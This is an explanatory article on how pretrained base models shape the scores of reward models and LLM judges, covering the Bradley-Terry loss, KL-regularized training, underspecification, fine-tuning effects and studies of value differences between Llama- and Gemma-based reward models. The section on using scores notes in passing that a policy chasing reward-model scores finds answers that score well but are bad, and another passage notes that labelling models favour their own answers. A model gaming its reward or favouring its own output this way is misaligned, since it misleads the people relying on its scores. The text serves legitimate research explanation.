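# How Base Models Shape Reward Models and LLM Judges

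## How does a pretrained language model become a reward model or a judge?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer. Chatbot developers use these scores in training. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns to score answers from people's choices between them, which are the "human feedback" in the name.

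Reward models usually start as the same kind of language model as the chatbots they score. They are trained on a vast amount of text before they are trained on human choices, and some effects of that earlier training remain in their scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that even values carry over. Developers can also skip the training on human choices and ask an ordinary large language model (LLM) which of two answers is better, taking its reply as the verdict. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

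### From raw text to preference data

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of them, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a large body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model by Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, an online gambling law and the 2009 calendar.

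Next comes instruction tuning, in which developers still train the model to predict the next token, but only on questions paired with good answers. Afterward, the model replies to a request instead of continuing it.

The developers then collect preference data, which consists of several answers to the same prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started from the pretrained model GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning. For the reward model, the contractors ranked the outputs of OpenAI's models on 33,000 prompts. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters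 to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues caution that these preferences were mostly those of the contractors and of the researchers who instructed them.

Human labels are expensive, so language models now label much of the preference data. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that these labels carry the labelling model's biases, including a tendency to favour its own answers.

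### The scalar head and the Bradley-Terry loss

To turn a language model into a scalar reward model, developers replace its output layer. At every position in a text, the network computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes what the network has extracted from the text so far. The original output layer converts the hidden state into one number for each token in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine the probabilities of the next token. The new layer, called a scalar head, multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the products to get the score.

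Developers apply the head only at the last token, because only that position's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt and answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a reward model built this way from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and a layer that converts the hidden state at the end of the response into a score. The head is new, but the rest of the network starts with the language model's weights. Training on preference data then adjusts the network.

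That training rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

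Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A, which explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red light, gets 1.2. Answer B, which claims that the sky reflects the sea, gets 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person will prefer A.

The Bradley-Terry loss for a single pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the labeller actually made:

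loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the labeller chose A, and −log 0.31, or about 1.17, if the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss, which widens the score gap where the labels agree with the scores and narrows or reverses it where they do not. Worse predictions lead to larger corrections, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin (say a difference of 5, which corresponds to a probability above 99%) has almost no further effect.

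The loss depends only on the differences between scores, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out. In the example, scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69% as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself.

Researchers have proposed many refinements of this loss, but these have brought little improvement so far. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared several variants on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. The plain version had the highest average score, 93.8, just ahead of a variant with an added temperature setting, which scored 93.7.

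### Using the scores: training and selection

With a reward model in hand, developers can train the policy, which is the term for the language model that is to score well. They could simply push it towards the highest scores it can get. But the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases the scores without restraint will sooner or later find answers that score well and are bad. The usual objective therefore has a second term that holds the policy back:

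expected reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the model its training started from, usually the instruction-tuned one. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the log-probability that π gives an answer minus the log-probability that π₀ gives the same answer, averaged over many answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two models are identical. A larger weight λ penalizes the divergence more heavily.

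This objective has an exact solution, which Christian and colleagues state (they write 1/β for λ):

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x),

with Z(x) as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates the formula, but it shows what λ does. Suppose the starting model gives the two answers about the sky equal probability. With λ = 1, the ideal policy produces the explanation about scattered light exp(0.8), or about 2.2, times as often as the one about the sea. With λ = 0.1 the factor is exp(8), nearly 3,000.

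The formula also shows that a language model can influence the trained policy in two ways. It does so directly through π₀, because an answer that the starting model hardly ever produces needs a very high score to become common. It also does so through r, because the reward model started as a language model. In the standard recipe Lambert describes, developers usually build the reward model from the same instruction-tuned model they later train as the policy. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to the starting model but does not correct the scores.

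Best-of-n selection uses a reward model without training the policy. A developer samples n answers to the same prompt, scores each one with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tried this with summaries as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. The method selects a bad answer if the reward model mistakenly gives it the highest score, and a larger n gives such an answer more chances to appear.

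### Three kinds of evaluator

The scalar reward model is the oldest design in common use. A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer and is trained on preference data to write its verdict as text, often after a critique. A prompted judge is an ordinary language model that gets no training for the task. The developer puts the question, the answers and some instructions in its prompt. The table shows the kind of output each would return for the two answers about the sky, with wording and scores invented for illustration.

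| Evaluator | Output layer | Training on preference data | Output for the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Scalar head | Yes | A: 1.2; B: 0.4 |
| Generative reward model | Unchanged | Yes | "A names the right mechanism. B repeats a common error. A: 8, B: 3." |
| Prompted judge | Unchanged | No | "Answer A is better." |

Much of the literature uses "LLM-as-a-judge" for both generative reward models and prompted judges, but the two can differ in what they inherit from the base model. Training on preference data may correct some of the traits a generative reward model inherits, whereas a prompted judge is just its base model with instructions in the prompt.

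A scalar reward model processes each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect the scores. Order can affect a judge that compares two answers in one prompt, so careful developers shuffle the answers. Generative reward models also depend more on the model they are built from. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that training one from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct failed, although the same model had worked well for the scalar version. Training succeeded only with a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

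### Which language model developers start from

Developers start from a language model because preference data alone cannot teach a network everything it needs to rank answers. To rank the two answers about the sky, a network has to process English and have some grasp of optics. It gets both from pretraining and could not learn either from tens of thousands of comparisons.

Reward models are usually trained from a checkpoint (a saved state of a model) taken after instruction tuning. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* by training reward models on the same preference data from different checkpoints derived from one pretrained model, Llama-3.1-8B. The reward model built directly on the pretrained version scored 72.9 on RewardBench, while the one built on the Tülu 3 project's instruction-tuned version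 scored 84.2. Most of the gain came from safety questions and difficult chat comparisons; the pretrained version already scored 93.9 on easy chat. The score fell with the later stages of Tülu 3's training, to 81.6 after preference training and 80.2 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This evidence comes from one pretrained model and one small dataset, but it supports starting after instruction tuning and suggests that the most extensively trained checkpoint need not be the best one.

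*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a well-documented recent recipe, follows the same custom. Liu, Zeng and colleagues built eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from Meta's Llama Instruct models and Alibaba's Qwen3 series, and trained them with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million for the main models. In the first stage, human annotators checked pairs under a strict protocol that let them use search engines and language models. A group of language models labelled further pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. The two answers appeared in random order. The second stage used no human labelling. One of its filters kept a pair unchanged if the best reward model so far agreed with its label, and otherwise passed the pair to the language models.

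Human work still contributed most of the improvement in this recipe. In a test on an early round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. But language models supplied many of the labels as well as the starting networks. A flaw that a reward model learns from such data may therefore also come from a language model, though a different one from its starting network.

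The results also allow a rough comparison of base models. With the same 26 million preference pairs and the same loss, the reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks and the one from Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3. Researchers use the term "inheritance" for differences that follow the base model when the preference data and training method are fixed. A study of a single reward model can't establish inheritance, because any flaw it finds might come from the preference data instead. Comparing reward models that share an origin doesn't help either, and many do share one. Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench had the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

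Researchers use the term "base model" in two senses. Lambert uses it narrowly, for a model fresh from pretraining. Ahrabian and colleagues apply it to 40 chat models, all of which had been through further training. Christian and colleagues use it for both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, though the reward models they trained themselves started from instruction-tuned ones. The broad sense, in which the base model is whatever language model the developer converted, fits the practice better. But an instruction-tuned model has often already been through preference training, on data that its developer may never have published, so a trait that a reward model takes from its base model need not come from pretraining. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine the pretrained version as well.

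## Why does preference training leave much of the base model in place?

Preference training often leaves much of the base model in place, even though it usually adjusts the whole network along with the new head and could in principle overwrite anything inherited from the base model. To explain why, this section starts with a simpler reward model in which only the head learns, and uses a little algebra to show where the base model's influence remains. It then turns to the complications of real training.

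### How a frozen base model shapes the scores

Write the scalar head's weighted sum as

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the hidden state at the end of answer y to prompt x and w holds the head's weights. Many heads also add a constant, which cancels in every comparison. Suppose that training leaves h fixed and changes only w, which starts at zero.

For a training pair, let d be the hidden state of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is −log σ(w · d), and gradient descent lowers it with the step

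w ← w + η · g · d, where g = σ(−w · d).

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and g is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the choice the labeller did not make. Both are positive, so each step adds a positive multiple of d to w. After training on n pairs,

w = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

with a positive number aᵢ for each pair. The score difference between two new answers A and B is therefore

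r(x, A) − r(x, B) = Σᵢ aᵢ · (dᵢ · [h(x, A) − h(x, B)]).

Each term measures how closely the difference between the new answers resembles the difference within one training pair. The labels determine the sign of each dᵢ, and training determines the weights aᵢ. But the resemblance depends only on h, which was fixed before preference training began. Two reward models trained on the same labels can therefore rank new answers differently because their base models represent those answers differently.

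In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule for a single training step, where the score of an unseen answer changes by η · g times the product of its hidden state with d. They conclude that the structure of the hidden states largely determines how a scalar reward model generalizes.

This dependence also makes reward models useful. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, trained reward models from four small language models to prefer agreement, and then tested them on paraphrases. The scalar reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. Reward models that compute scores from the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens ranked only about 2% correctly after training on the same pairs. A scalar reward model can handle new wording because its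 base model already represents the old and new wordings as similar, but the same similarities can also carry over unwanted properties.

Reward models with a frozen base can also work well. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) left the language model unchanged and trained a small head on 256 features extracted from its hidden states. With about 1,000 labelled examples per task, the resulting reward model beat most of the fine-tuned ones in the comparison on tests of truthfulness and safety. Having so few labels favours a small head, and the base models were already instruction-tuned, but much of what a reward model needs was evidently present before its own training began.

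The algebra is exact only for a linear head. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, got its best results from a two-layer head. Such a head can combine the entries of h in more complicated ways, but h is still its only input.

### Two attributes that always rise together

An example with invented numbers shows how the base model can determine a ranking. Suppose the preferred answer in every training pair is one unit clearer and one unit warmer than the rejected one. Base model A represents clarity at scale 2 and warmth at scale 1, so an answer with one unit of each has the hidden state (2, 1). Base model B reverses the scales, so the same answer has the hidden state (1, 2). An answer with neither quality is (0, 0) in both models.

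For base A, every training pair has d = (2, 1), so training can only make w a multiple of (2, 1). For base B it can only make w a multiple of (1, 2). If training stops when the multiple is exactly 1, the two reward models give these scores:

| Answer | Score with base A | Score with base B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and warm | 5 | 5 |
| Neither clear nor warm | 0 | 0 |
| Clear but cold | 4 | 1 |
| Warm but muddled | 1 | 4 |

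Both reward models give the labelled choice a probability above 99%. Their losses are equal at every step of training, so neither a training curve nor a test on more pairs of the same kind could distinguish them. However, given a choice between the clear but cold answer and the warm but muddled one, the reward model from A gives a 95% chance that a person will prefer the clear one, while the reward model from B gives a 5% chance.

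The scale of an attribute affects the score twice, first when it shapes w during training and again when w multiplies the hidden state of a new answer, so a twofold difference in scale becomes a fourfold difference in score. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) warns that a reward model may "inherit and amplify" signals in its starting model that are unrelated to preference, and this squaring is one simple way the amplification could happen.

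More data of the same kind would only increase the multiple and widen the gap between the two mixed answers. A pair that sets clarity against warmth would help. If labellers preferred the warm but muddled answer, base A's head could satisfy both kinds of pair with weights such as w = (0, 1), and its ranking of the mixed answers would reverse.

### Many reward functions fit the same preferences

Many functions can fit the same training data equally well but differ on other inputs, which machine-learning researchers call underspecification. Real preference data probably allow a lot of it, because good qualities tend to occur together. A careful answer may also be longer, better organized and more polite than a careless one, and the label doesn't record which of these qualities the labeller cared about.

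In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models were underspecified in practice. Models with nearly the same accuracy on familiar data disagreed on other answers, and they disagreed more if their base models came from different pretraining runs.

When several functions fit the preference data equally well, the scales at which the base model represents attributes determine which one training picks. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting with fixed hidden states and one-token answers, that a head which can fit every training pair eventually points, whatever its initial weights, in the direction of the smallest w that gives each pair a score gap of at least 1. For base A in the example, that w is (0.4, 0.2). An attribute that the base model represents at a large scale needs only a small weight to produce the gap, so the smallest w relies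 on it most.

In practice, developers stop training long before this limit, and they usually start the head at random values instead of zero. Training then leaves w at its random starting value in any direction along which no training pair differs. This adds some noise to the scores, but the noise comes from the random seed and isn't inherited from the base model.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, so it also leaves the overall level of each prompt's scores undetermined, however many comparisons are used. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that each prompt x can have its own constant C(x), added to the scores of all its answers. A reward model could score all answers to a chemistry question around 20 and all answers to a request for a poem around −5 without losing accuracy. With a frozen base model, the part of the hidden state shared by all answers to a prompt cancels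 out of every difference d. The head still multiplies that part when it computes a score, so the base model's representation of the prompt helps set the constant.

For most uses C(x) is harmless. It cancels when a developer compares answers to the same prompt, and in the formula for the ideal policy the factor Z(x) absorbs it. It does matter to a developer who discards every answer below a fixed score, since the cut-off would be stricter for some prompts than for others. It also matters when developers combine several reward models by taking their median or lowest score, because each may have a different constant. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small penalty to the loss, proportional to

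(r(x, preferred answer) + r(x, rejected answer))²,

which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite values around zero and so fixes the constant. The penalty cannot settle the choice between clarity and warmth. For that, developers need different comparisons.

### What changes when the whole network learns

Most developers do not freeze the base model. *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural norms, uses typical full fine-tuning, training a randomly initialized head together with all the weights of a Qwen3 model. Because h changes during this kind of training, the sum above no longer describes the scores exactly. Razin and colleagues show that the extra terms depend on the details of the network and are hard to interpret. But they trained whole networks in their experiments, including the one with paraphrases, and the predictions from the frozen case still held.

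Work on image models suggests that preference training leaves much of the base model in place because fine-tuning mainly changes how a model represents inputs like those in its training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fully fine-tuning a two-layer linear network changes its features only along directions that occur in the fine-tuning data, and leaves them unchanged in every other direction. The separation was less strict in deep networks, but features still changed more for images like those in the fine-tuning data than for other images.

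The same analysis applies to the example of clarity and warmth if a linear layer supplies the hidden states and training adjusts this layer and the head in very small steps at the same learning rate. When the reward model from base A again separates the training pair by 5 points, it scores the clear but cold answer about 3.6 and the warm but muddled one about 1.4, compared with 4 and 1 when the base was frozen. Full fine-tuning therefore narrows the gap from 3 to about 2.1 but keeps the order the same. With base B, the two answers' scores are swapped. No training pair requires a choice between clarity and warmth, so the layer's representation of that contrast never changes.

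Deep networks are not linear, and what survives preference training in them may not faithfully reflect the base model's leanings. Kumar and colleagues found that, compared with training only the head, full fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 83% to 85% on images like those used in training but lowered it from 66% to 59% on unfamiliar ones. They attribute the drop to the head adapting to the altered features of the training images, while the features of other images stay largely unaltered. A reward model could fail in the same way on answers unlike those in its preference data, because its new head would not match the old features.

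Much of the damage came from starting with a random head. When Kumar and colleagues trained the head alone before training the whole network, the features changed 10 to 100 times less than with ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on unfamiliar images was 10 points higher. In a reward model, this method would preserve the base model's unwanted leanings along with its knowledge.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked whether full fine-tuning sometimes behaves like training on fixed features. The features they considered are the gradients of the output, rather than the hidden states. These gradients measure how the output would change with a tiny change in each of the network's parameters. If they hardly change during training, a training example affects the output for a new example in proportion to the similarity between the two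 examples' gradients before fine-tuning. This similarity is the "kernel" of the title, and it has the same role as h for a frozen base.

The experiments tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a small language model trained to fill in missing words, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. On eight of the tasks, fine-tuning consistently behaved as the kernel view predicts. This depended on phrasing each task as a missing word that the model could fill in with its existing output layer. The theory excludes models that need a new, randomly initialized head, such as scalar reward models, so the result fits judges that answer in words better. The experiments also used far less data than preference training with tens of thousands of pairs.

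Developers also make choices that limit how far h can move. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it. Training changes only the thin matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits the kinds of change they can make. Christian and colleagues trained their reward models this way, with rank 32, a learning rate of 0.00001 and two passes through the data. *CRISP* also uses two passes, with learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00002. At these rates, a single step changes each weight very little, and the model sees each pair only twice. A pair also has little further effect on the weights once the reward model ranks it correctly by a wide margin.

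The evidence on how much LoRA preserves comes from ordinary language models. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) measured how well models kept their earlier abilities during further training. After instruction tuning on code, a model trained with LoRA at rank 64 scored 0.509 on the measure of earlier abilities, while a fully fine-tuned one scored 0.414. Models forgot more the longer they were trained. In mathematics, however, a LoRA model with rank 256 forgot nearly as much as a fully fine-tuned one.

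*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) adds that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning after one task but can forget more after several tasks in sequence, because unusual new directions accumulate in the weights. A reward model trained with LoRA over several rounds of preference training may therefore lose more of its base model than one would expect from an adapter. Neither study measured values, and a model's leanings could change while its test scores stay the same, or the reverse.

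### What researchers have seen inside reward models

All of this explains how a reward model could inherit values from its base model, but it doesn't show that inheritance actually works this way. No one has yet shown the internal mechanism directly. Christian and colleagues list the question among the limitations of their study and call for interpretability tools to answer it.

The tools are at an early stage. Several projects use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. *SAFER* (2025) used one to find safety-related features inside a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) built the reward model's head directly on such features, so a developer can shift a preference by changing the weight of the matching feature. These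 methods can show what a finished reward model responds to. To show that the reward model inherited a feature, researchers would also have to trace it back to the base model.

A network's final hidden state is a sum of contributions from its components, so multiplying each contribution by the head's weights w splits the score exactly into parts. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested whether the components with the largest parts also matter most to the score. He swapped each component's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer and recorded how much the score changed. In two reward models built from Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the sizes of the parts did not predict the effects of the swaps, with average rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03. Other components may compensate for a change in one of them, which the sum does not capture.

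This single-author preprint covers only two reward models, but it is a reason for caution about the formula r = w · h. The formula correctly describes how the last layer computes the score, but it is little help in identifying which earlier parts of the network caused that score. A direct demonstration would need an intervention. Researchers could alter a base model's representation of a value before preference training, then check whether the reward model's ranking changes as predicted.

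### Missing knowledge, shared errors and leanings

A reward model can inherit several kinds of flaw, which need different tests. One is missing knowledge or skill. If a base model represents two answers almost identically, no head of reasonable size can score them far apart. A base model that knows no optics might represent the two explanations of the blue sky as little more than fluent sentences about light. In the numerical example, the missing knowledge would be an attribute at scale 0, which adds nothing to any score no matter how many labels reward it. Full fine-tuning can teach the network to separate answers like those in the training data, but not the physics needed to judge new ones. Benchmarks with correct answers can detect this kind of flaw.

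Reward models can also share errors, overrating or underrating the same answers. This happens if their base models represent some bad answers, such as a long, confident reply that never gets to the question, as similar to good ones. Comparing these reward models won't expose the error because they agree, so people have to check the answers. Shared errors aren't always inherited from base models. Eisenstein and colleagues found errors shared by reward models that came from separate pretraining runs but were trained on the same preference data.

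The remaining kind is a tendency to favor one acceptable answer over another, as when choosing between clarity and warmth. The base model represents the difference well, and neither ranking is a mistake, so a benchmark that counts correct choices will not detect this tendency. Christian and colleagues relate their findings to "model multiplicity", in which models with similar measured performance can differ in their internal representations or in their behavior on individual cases. The value differences they report follow the model family and persist across model sizes and minor versions, whereas differences between similarly performing models might usually be attributed to chance in training, such as the random seed.

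## Do reward models take on the values of their base models?

When scoring answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, reward models built from Llama models tend to favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built from Google's Gemma models tend to favour words about relationships, such as "love" and "friendship". The underlying language models differ in the same way, even before instruction tuning. Most of this evidence comes from two studies by overlapping teams. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to list the answers a reward model scores highest. In 2026, Christian and colleagues combined this method with word lists from psychology to measure values.

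### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers have to infer what a scalar reward model values from the scores it gives to answers they supply. In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This exhaustive token search is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, and it takes about 128,000 scores for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma 2 model. The method stops at one token because two-token answers would run to billions of combinations. Vocabularies also contain emoji, pieces of words and fragments of code, so the search scores many replies that no chatbot would give.

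The ten reward models were among the best on the RewardBench leaderboard. Six were built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2 models. One developer, Ray2333, had used the same preference data to build reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery".

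The lowest scores also differed. The reward model built on Gemma gave them mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the one built on Llama gave them mostly to fragments of code. In 2025 the researchers interpreted this as a sign that the Gemma-based model had learned more about avoiding harm and the Llama-based model more about being helpful. Both had the same preference data, so the difference more likely comes from the base models. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect these words appear mostly in rejected answers in the preference data, which would explain why the two models share this flaw.

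The contrast between "love" and "freedom" isn't typical of the ten models. The table shows each model's top answer and the highest rank that any spelling of "freedom" reached.

| Base model | Developer | Top answer | Best position of "freedom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | nicolinho | LOVE | below 20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Skywork (version 0.2) | LOVE | below 20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Skywork (first version) | LOVE | below 20 |
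| Gemma 2 2B | Ray2333 | LOVE | below 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork (version 0.2) | LIFE | below 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | nicolinho | LOVE | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LxzGordon | Love | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Ray2333 | LOVE | below 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ray2333 | freedom | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | RLHFlow | LOVE | below 20 |

Four of the six Llama-based reward models, including the larger one from Ray2333, ranked a form of "love" first. The model that ranked "freedom" first scored it only slightly above "LOVE" (3.36 versus 3.25), which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 53% chance that a person would prefer "freedom". Still, "freedom" reached the top twenty for three Llama-based models and no Gemma-based ones, so the families may differ in degree.

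To compare whole rankings, Christian and colleagues (2026) computed Kendall's τ for every pair of reward models. This correlation is 1 if two rankings put every two tokens in the same order and −1 if they always disagree. Whether two reward models shared a base model explained 27% of the variation in these correlations (R² = .27).

The effect of the base model looks much smaller after accounting for other similarities. When Christian and colleagues added developer, size and RewardBench rank, closeness in rank predicted most of the variation, and the base model missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .10). A stepwise regression, which adds and drops factors to find the best fit, kept the base model, but with a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.69 for rank.

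These numbers are hard to interpret. The three highest-ranked reward models all had Gemma 2 27B as their base, so rank and base model overlap. If the base model affects a reward model's rank, controlling for rank also removes part of the base model's effect from the estimate. There are also only 45 pairs, and they violate ordinary regression's assumption of independent observations because each of the ten models appears in nine pairs.

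The 2025 study also found that reward models tended to score common English words higher than rare ones, which may be another trace of pretraining. This held for eight of the ten models on the "greatest thing" question and seven on a question about the worst thing. This could be partly because positive words are more common, but after the researchers controlled for how positive each word is, the effect remained in five models on the first question and eight on the second. They suggest that word frequencies carry over from the base model into the scores. But preference data also contain common words, and the study did not separate the two sources.

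### Agency, communion and five moral foundations

In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues used two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated, instead of interpreting the top answers themselves. The Big Two dictionary lists words for agency, which means pursuing individual goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and for communion, which means forming and keeping relationships ("love", "friends", "relationships"). The Moral Foundations Dictionary 2 covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Some Big Two entries are only word stems, and the researchers completed these by hand because automatic completion would have counted "winter" as a form of "win".

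The same ten reward models scored the words as answers to 54 prompts. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with slight variations in wording, such as "of all time" instead of "ever". For each model and prompt, the researchers took the median rank of the words in each category. They then tested whether these medians differed between the two families.

| Category | Ranked higher as the best thing by | Ranked higher as the worst thing by |
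|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama-based models | Gemma-based models |
| Communion | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models |
| Care | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models |
| Authority | Llama-based models | Llama-based models |
| Loyalty | Gemma-based models | Gemma-based models |
| Sanctity | Gemma-based models | Gemma-based models |
| Fairness | Llama-based models | no clear difference |

The worst-thing prompts help check whether a reward model treats agency as good or just scores agency words highly whatever the question, perhaps because they are common or sound like a proper answer. If the model treats agency as good, it should rank agency words higher when the prompt asks for the best thing and lower when it asks for the worst.

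Agency, communion and care pass this check, but authority, loyalty and sanctity fail it because the same family ranked those words higher under both kinds of prompt. The differences in those last three categories are statistically significant but are weak evidence about moral values.

For agency and communion, Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values) was between 0.40 and 0.43, which the researchers call a medium effect. The two families still overlap a great deal. If the values follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher family exceeds one from the lower family about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

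The highest-scoring tokens matter most for training, and in both model families more of them were communion words than agency words. The ten highest-scoring tokens for each Gemma-based model included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

### The same gap in the language models

If reward models inherit this difference, it should already exist in the language models. Christian and colleagues checked the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They took 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies and ranked them by the log-probability each model gave them as answers to the 54 prompts. On prompts about the best thing, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on prompts about the worst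 thing.

The pretrained versions of the two models showed the same pattern, and the statistical evidence for it was nearly as strong (F = 43.2, against 58.3 after instruction tuning; p < .001 for both), so the developers' later training can't be the only source of the difference.

Some of a pretrained model's leanings don't reach the reward model. In 2025, Christian and colleagues listed the most likely next tokens after the "greatest thing" question for ten Gemma models. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" were near the top for the pretrained versions, but not for the instruction-tuned versions or the reward models. Later training evidently removes some leanings, so one found in a pretrained model won't necessarily last.

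### The difference between two language models as a reward

The comparison so far depends on words chosen in advance. To find out where two language models differ most across their whole shared vocabulary, Christian and colleagues used the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. With π₁ as the starting model, π₂ as the trained one and λ as the KL weight, taking logarithms on both sides gives

log π₂(y | x) = log π₁(y | x) + r(x, y) / λ − log Z(x),

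and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ · log[π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + c(x), with c(x) = λ · log Z(x).

This is the implicit reward between the two models. An answer has a high implicit reward if π₂ gives it a much higher probability than π₁ does. The order of the answers doesn't depend on c(x), which is constant for each prompt, or on the size of λ.

The formula holds for any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other, provided that π₁ gives some probability to every answer π₂ can produce. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This reward describes how the two models differ, but its existence is not evidence that a real reward model contains it.

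The raw log-ratio has a serious flaw, which is that it can give high scores to answers neither model would produce in practice. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 2% of the time and Llama 40% of the time. The ratio is 20, and its logarithm is about 3.0. If Gemma gives a fragment of code a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ and Llama gives it 10⁻⁹, the ratio is 100,000 and its logarithm is about 11.5, so the fragment scores far higher than "Freedom".

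The researchers therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With p for the first model's probability and q for the second's, this mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR) is

MWLR = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p).

| Token | Gemma (p) | Llama (q) | Log-ratio | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 0.63 |
| Fragment of code | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | 11.5 | 0.000000006 |

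The weighting removes the junk, but the resulting MWLR scores are no longer the reward in the formula, so training Gemma on them would not produce Llama.

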